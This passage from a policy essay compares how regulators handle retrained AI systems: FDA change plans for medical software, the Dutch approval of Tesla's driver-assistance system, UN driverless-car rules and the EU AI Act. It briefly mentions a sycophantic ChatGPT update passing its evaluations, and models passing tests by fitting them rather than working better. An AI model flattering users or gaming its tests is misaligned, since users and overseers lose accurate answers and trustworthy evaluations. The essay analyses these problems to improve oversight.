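Some changes fall outside any plan. The stroke software could not start diagnosing brain tumours under its plan, because that would be a new intended use. A new type of scanner would need a new application unless the plan had named it, and the maker could not use the plan to release a version that failed the protocol's tests. Makers generally need the FDA's agreement to change a plan. Baumhardt (2025) found in *Small Change* that the types of change suitable for a plan hardly differ between the draft and final guidance. Suitable changes include better performance, new kinds of input and limited extensions, such as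 to another group of patients.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early device with such a plan. The software guides a nurse or doctor in moving an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. It is well suited to such a plan because later versions can be trained on more examples without changing what the software is for.

Models that predict patients' outcomes are harder to plan for. In the hospital simulation, successful warnings spoiled the records that the next version learned from. A protocol for such a model should therefore require hospitals to record which warnings their staff acted on.

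### How Europe handles vehicle updates

Before a carmaker can sell a new type of vehicle in the EU, a national authority has to approve it. UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU applies, extends this system to software. The carmaker must have a certified process for managing updates, track software versions, and determine whether each update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the carmaker must go back to the authority before releasing the update.

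The authority can then amend the paperwork, extend the approval after further tests, or require a new approval. But the maker first judges what the change affects. An engineer who had not noticed that an old feature depended on a prediction model, as in the school-bus example, could honestly report that retraining the model affected nothing else.

UN Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance systems, which a person supervises. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, initially only in small production runs. The EU regulation requires tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and safety reports once the vehicles are in use.

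### Tesla's evidence under Article 39

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) conflicted with Regulation No. 171, so the company applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, describes this as a procedure for new technologies. The applicant must show that its system is at least as safe as the existing rules require. A national authority can then provisionally approve the system for its own country, and other countries may accept that approval while the EU decides.

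Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of evidence for the application, lists five exemptions. Two would let the car start manoeuvres such as lane changes without asking the driver to hold the wheel, on motorways and on other roads. The third would allow this even when the driver seems distracted. The fourth would permit sharper cornering, and the fifth would let the car exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic. Tesla argues that rules written for predictable, hand-coded systems do not fit a neural network that has learned to imitate good drivers.

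The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system on 10 April 2026. It had studied Tesla's data and tested the system itself.

| Evidence | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 2 billion miles by customers in 2025 | 40–69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with active safety features in North America | Software differs from the European version |
| 793,000 miles by Tesla's engineering fleet in eight European countries | No collisions that Tesla attributed to the system | Too few miles to measure serious crashes |
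| More than 230,000 checks on fixed routes in six European cities | No safety-critical events; over 99% passed | Many checks on the same roads |
| More than 1,000 test runs by RDW | RDW concluded that the system met the requirements | Commercial secrecy limits what RDW can publish |

There was more besides. Electrek (2026) reports over 13,000 rides with customers, 4,500 test scenarios on tracks and documents covering more than 400 requirements.

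The largest body of evidence is the least relevant to the European version. RDW warns that the American and European versions are not comparable because their software and functions differ. Tesla also acknowledges that its fleet studies don't control for weather, time of day or heavy traffic. If people switch the system on mainly when driving is easy, it will look safer than it is. Tesla separated the results by type of road, which removes some of this bias.

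RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* puts more weight on European data. RDW compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that did not, using 1.8 million km (about 1.1 million miles) of driving in Europe, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. These data better match the product RDW approved, but they cover too few miles, by Kalra and Paddock's figures, to show that even the rate of reported crashes matches that of human drivers. To assess rare crashes, RDW therefore had to choose between this small record and a larger one from different software.

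Even the European record probably covers several versions. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026) identifies the approved version as 2026.3.6. Tesla numbers its software by year and week, so this version dates from early 2026. Testing had gone on for 18 months before the approval, so most of the test driving was presumably done with older software. RDW may have repeated the important tests on the final version, but its explanation does not break the results down by version.

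Two months after the approval, a Reuters investigation found that Tesla had made its safety statistics look better than they were to win it, as Nieuws.nl's *Reuters* (2026) reported. RDW denied that Tesla had given it misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). RDW's own tests and its check of the statistics support the denial, though outsiders cannot repeat that check without the data. However, RDW's claim about the system became more modest, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe" in June.

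By June nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands, without what RDW calls "any relevant incidents". This is useful evidence that the system has no common faults, but the distance is too short to show much about fatal ones. Even at the US death rate for human drivers, we would expect only about 0.16 deaths over that distance.

### What a later version needs

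Tesla soon wanted to change the approved system. Drivers had been able to let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit that campaigns for road safety, called on governments to reject two speed functions. Germany said it would support EU approval if Tesla limited the margin to 10% and renamed the system.

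In November RDW approved both changes at Tesla's request, as Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving, and the speed margin returns to zero each time the car starts. RDW found that the update would not make the cars drive worse or have unexpected effects. It did not amend the existing approval, but it informed the nine other EU countries that had accepted it, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026).

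This was an easy case because engineers can lower a speed setting without retraining the model, and the effect is simple to check. A retrained network could drive differently at every junction while its name, settings and list of functions stayed the same. Under the general rules, Tesla has to tell RDW about changes that affect the approval, and RDW can ask for more tests. RDW has not published a threshold for how much retraining would require more tests. This will soon matter because Tesla plans to release a much larger version 15, according to The Next Web.

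RDW can notice problems between approvals through Tesla's mandatory safety reports, which it temporarily requires monthly instead of yearly. It can also investigate the company or impose measures on it. The monthly reports would be more useful if they separated results by software version.

EU governments may vote on approval for the whole bloc on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). The EU had already postponed the meeting once, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. If the EU refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later.

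Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission wants further safety-related changes before approval. The version released across the EU will therefore differ from the one RDW approved in April, and the case for approving it will rest partly on older test results. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects that the committee meets behind closed doors and relies on a single national approval. The objection is strongest on access to evidence, because the public cannot see most of the data, although other countries' experts can challenge RDW's conclusions.

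### American recalls

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks for defects after release. Waymo did not need NHTSA's approval for its school-bus hotfix (recall 25E084), which it began installing six days after deciding to release it. NHTSA had also not reviewed the August update that introduced the fault.

Recalls are also a poor record of a model's changes, because a company has to file one when it finds a safety defect but can retrain a model many times without filing anything. The European system at least requires the maker to ask, before each release, whether the update affects its approval. Prior approval also meant that governments could demand a lower speed margin as a condition of their votes, without first proving that the old one had caused crashes.

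### The new UN rules for driverless cars

The UN regulation on automated driving that governments drafted in 2024 and 2025 is close to taking effect. The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July. It will enter into force as Regulation No. 185 six months after that notice, unless more than a fifth of the countries object by then. It applies to automated driving systems such as those in robotaxis, not to driver assistance like Tesla's.

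GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records that the regulation relies more on three sources of assurance than on fixed tests with pass marks. The manufacturer must have a safety management system (the organisation and procedures by which it controls risk), present a safety case, and monitor its vehicles in service and report the results. According to Connected Automated Driving, the January draft required a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver".

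Requiring a safety case suits retraining better than a fixed list of tests. A model could learn to pass a published braking test while getting worse at something the test leaves out, but a safety case has to cover all of the model's intended use. However, two authorities could judge the same safety case differently, and they will need staff who can tell whether a maker has updated its evidence or resubmitted the old evidence under a new version number.

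Drafters paid particular attention to software updates. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British proposal from September 2025 for an annex on updates, and another from November to delete a paragraph on validating them. The November proposal may have been meant to avoid duplicating Regulation No. 156.

Monitoring in service is the least developed part of these requirements. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (April 2026) described safety assessment of vehicles in use as still "conceptual, not yet operational". The EU-funded project CERTAIN is designing a system for this assessment. Until authorities can collect safety data from vehicles in use, they will depend on what manufacturers report.

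The United States helped draft a parallel text, a global technical regulation for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that this regulation is also built around safety cases. It would change American practice only if NHTSA adopted rules based on it.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is unusual in referring directly to feedback loops. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Three of its articles cover changes to these systems.

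Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Suppose a hiring system slightly favours graduates of one university, so that they make up 70% of the people it recommends. Employers interview only the people it recommends and hire one in ten of them, regardless of university. About 70% of the people hired will then come from the favoured university, even if other candidates are just as good. If a new version is trained on these results, with everyone else counted as a rejection, the data will appear to confirm the bias and the new version will learn it.

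Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. Changes to a learning system do not count as substantial modifications if the provider decided on them in advance and described them at the first assessment. This resembles an FDA change plan, except that for most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the plan before release.

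Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. In the hiring example, a provider could do this properly only if some employers also interviewed applicants the system had ranked low, because records of the people hired would not show which good applicants it had rejected.

It is unclear whether "continue to learn" includes a model that engineers retrain and release every few months. The Act elsewhere describes adaptive systems as able to change while in use, which suggests the phrase covers only systems that learn that way. If so, Article 15's rule on feedback loops would not apply to most of the retraining loops that companies run today, although the same bias could build up in them. Article 72 would apply either way, and the Act's general definition of a substantial modification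 could still exempt a planned change from a new assessment.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The package has since entered into force, according to a headline listed alongside ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). If lawmakers kept the proposed dates, none of the three articles binds providers of high-risk systems yet.

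Cars are largely exempt from the Act, which leaves them to vehicle law. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take some of the Act's requirements into account, including Article 15 but not Articles 43 or 72.

A chatbot is high-risk if its provider offers it for a purpose on the Act's list, such as ranking job applicants, but not merely because many people use it. Separate rules have applied since August 2025 to the general-purpose models behind chatbots, and developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. These rules could cover a dangerous update to ChatGPT, but they contain no equivalent of Article 15's duty on feedback loops. That duty is the only provision that describes the main weakness of a reward based on thumbs-up ratings, and it does not apply to general chatbots.

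| | Before the first release | When the maker retrains the model | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical software, US | The FDA authorises the device and any change plan | The maker releases planned changes that pass its tests, and applies again for other significant ones | The maker reports serious harm, and the FDA can intervene |
| Cars, EU | A national authority tests and approves the system | The maker reports changes that affect the approval, and the authority decides whether to test again | The maker sends regular safety reports |
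| Cars, US | The maker certifies its own vehicle | The maker decides | NHTSA investigates, and the maker must recall defective vehicles |
| High-risk AI, EU, once the duties apply | For most uses, the provider assesses itself | The provider repeats the assessment after a substantial change that it had not planned | The provider monitors performance and reports serious incidents |

### Faster fixes and the maker's own tests

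The case for approving changes in advance is that delay also harms people. Suppose hospitals use the stroke software on 1,000 stroke patients each month. The current version misses 120 of them, and a retrained one would miss 90. If a new FDA review delayed the update by four months, the software would miss 120 more strokes over that period than it would have with the update.

The case against the plan is that the maker runs the tests and has a commercial interest in passing them. A bad update might miss 150 strokes a month, 30 more than the current version. If doctors took two years to notice, it would miss 720 more strokes in that time. Assuming that a full review would stop every bad update, the plan prevents more missed strokes than it causes as long as fewer than one in seven released updates is bad. If doctors noticed within four months, this would still be true with almost half of the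 updates bad.

How many bad updates get through depends on the test. Suppose one in five of the versions the maker trains is bad. With the protocol's 300 scans, only about 2% of the versions that pass would be bad, and the plan would clearly help patients. If the scans no longer represented the hospitals' patients, or the training team had effectively learned the answers, a bad version might pass as easily as a good one. About 20% of releases would then be bad under the same written protocol, and patients would be better off waiting for the FDA.

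Regulators could keep most of the speed without relying entirely on the maker if an independent laboratory held the test scans, ran each candidate on them and reported only whether it passed. For software, this might take hours instead of months. The laboratory would have to replace the scans regularly, because test sets become less reliable with repeated use. Driving is harder to test this way because the laboratory would need a simulator that regulators trusted.

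An outside laboratory would still test only what the plan listed. If OpenAI had needed an approved plan for ChatGPT in early 2025, the plan would probably have listed the evaluations OpenAI was already using. None of them measured sycophancy, so the April update could have passed without anyone misreporting the results.
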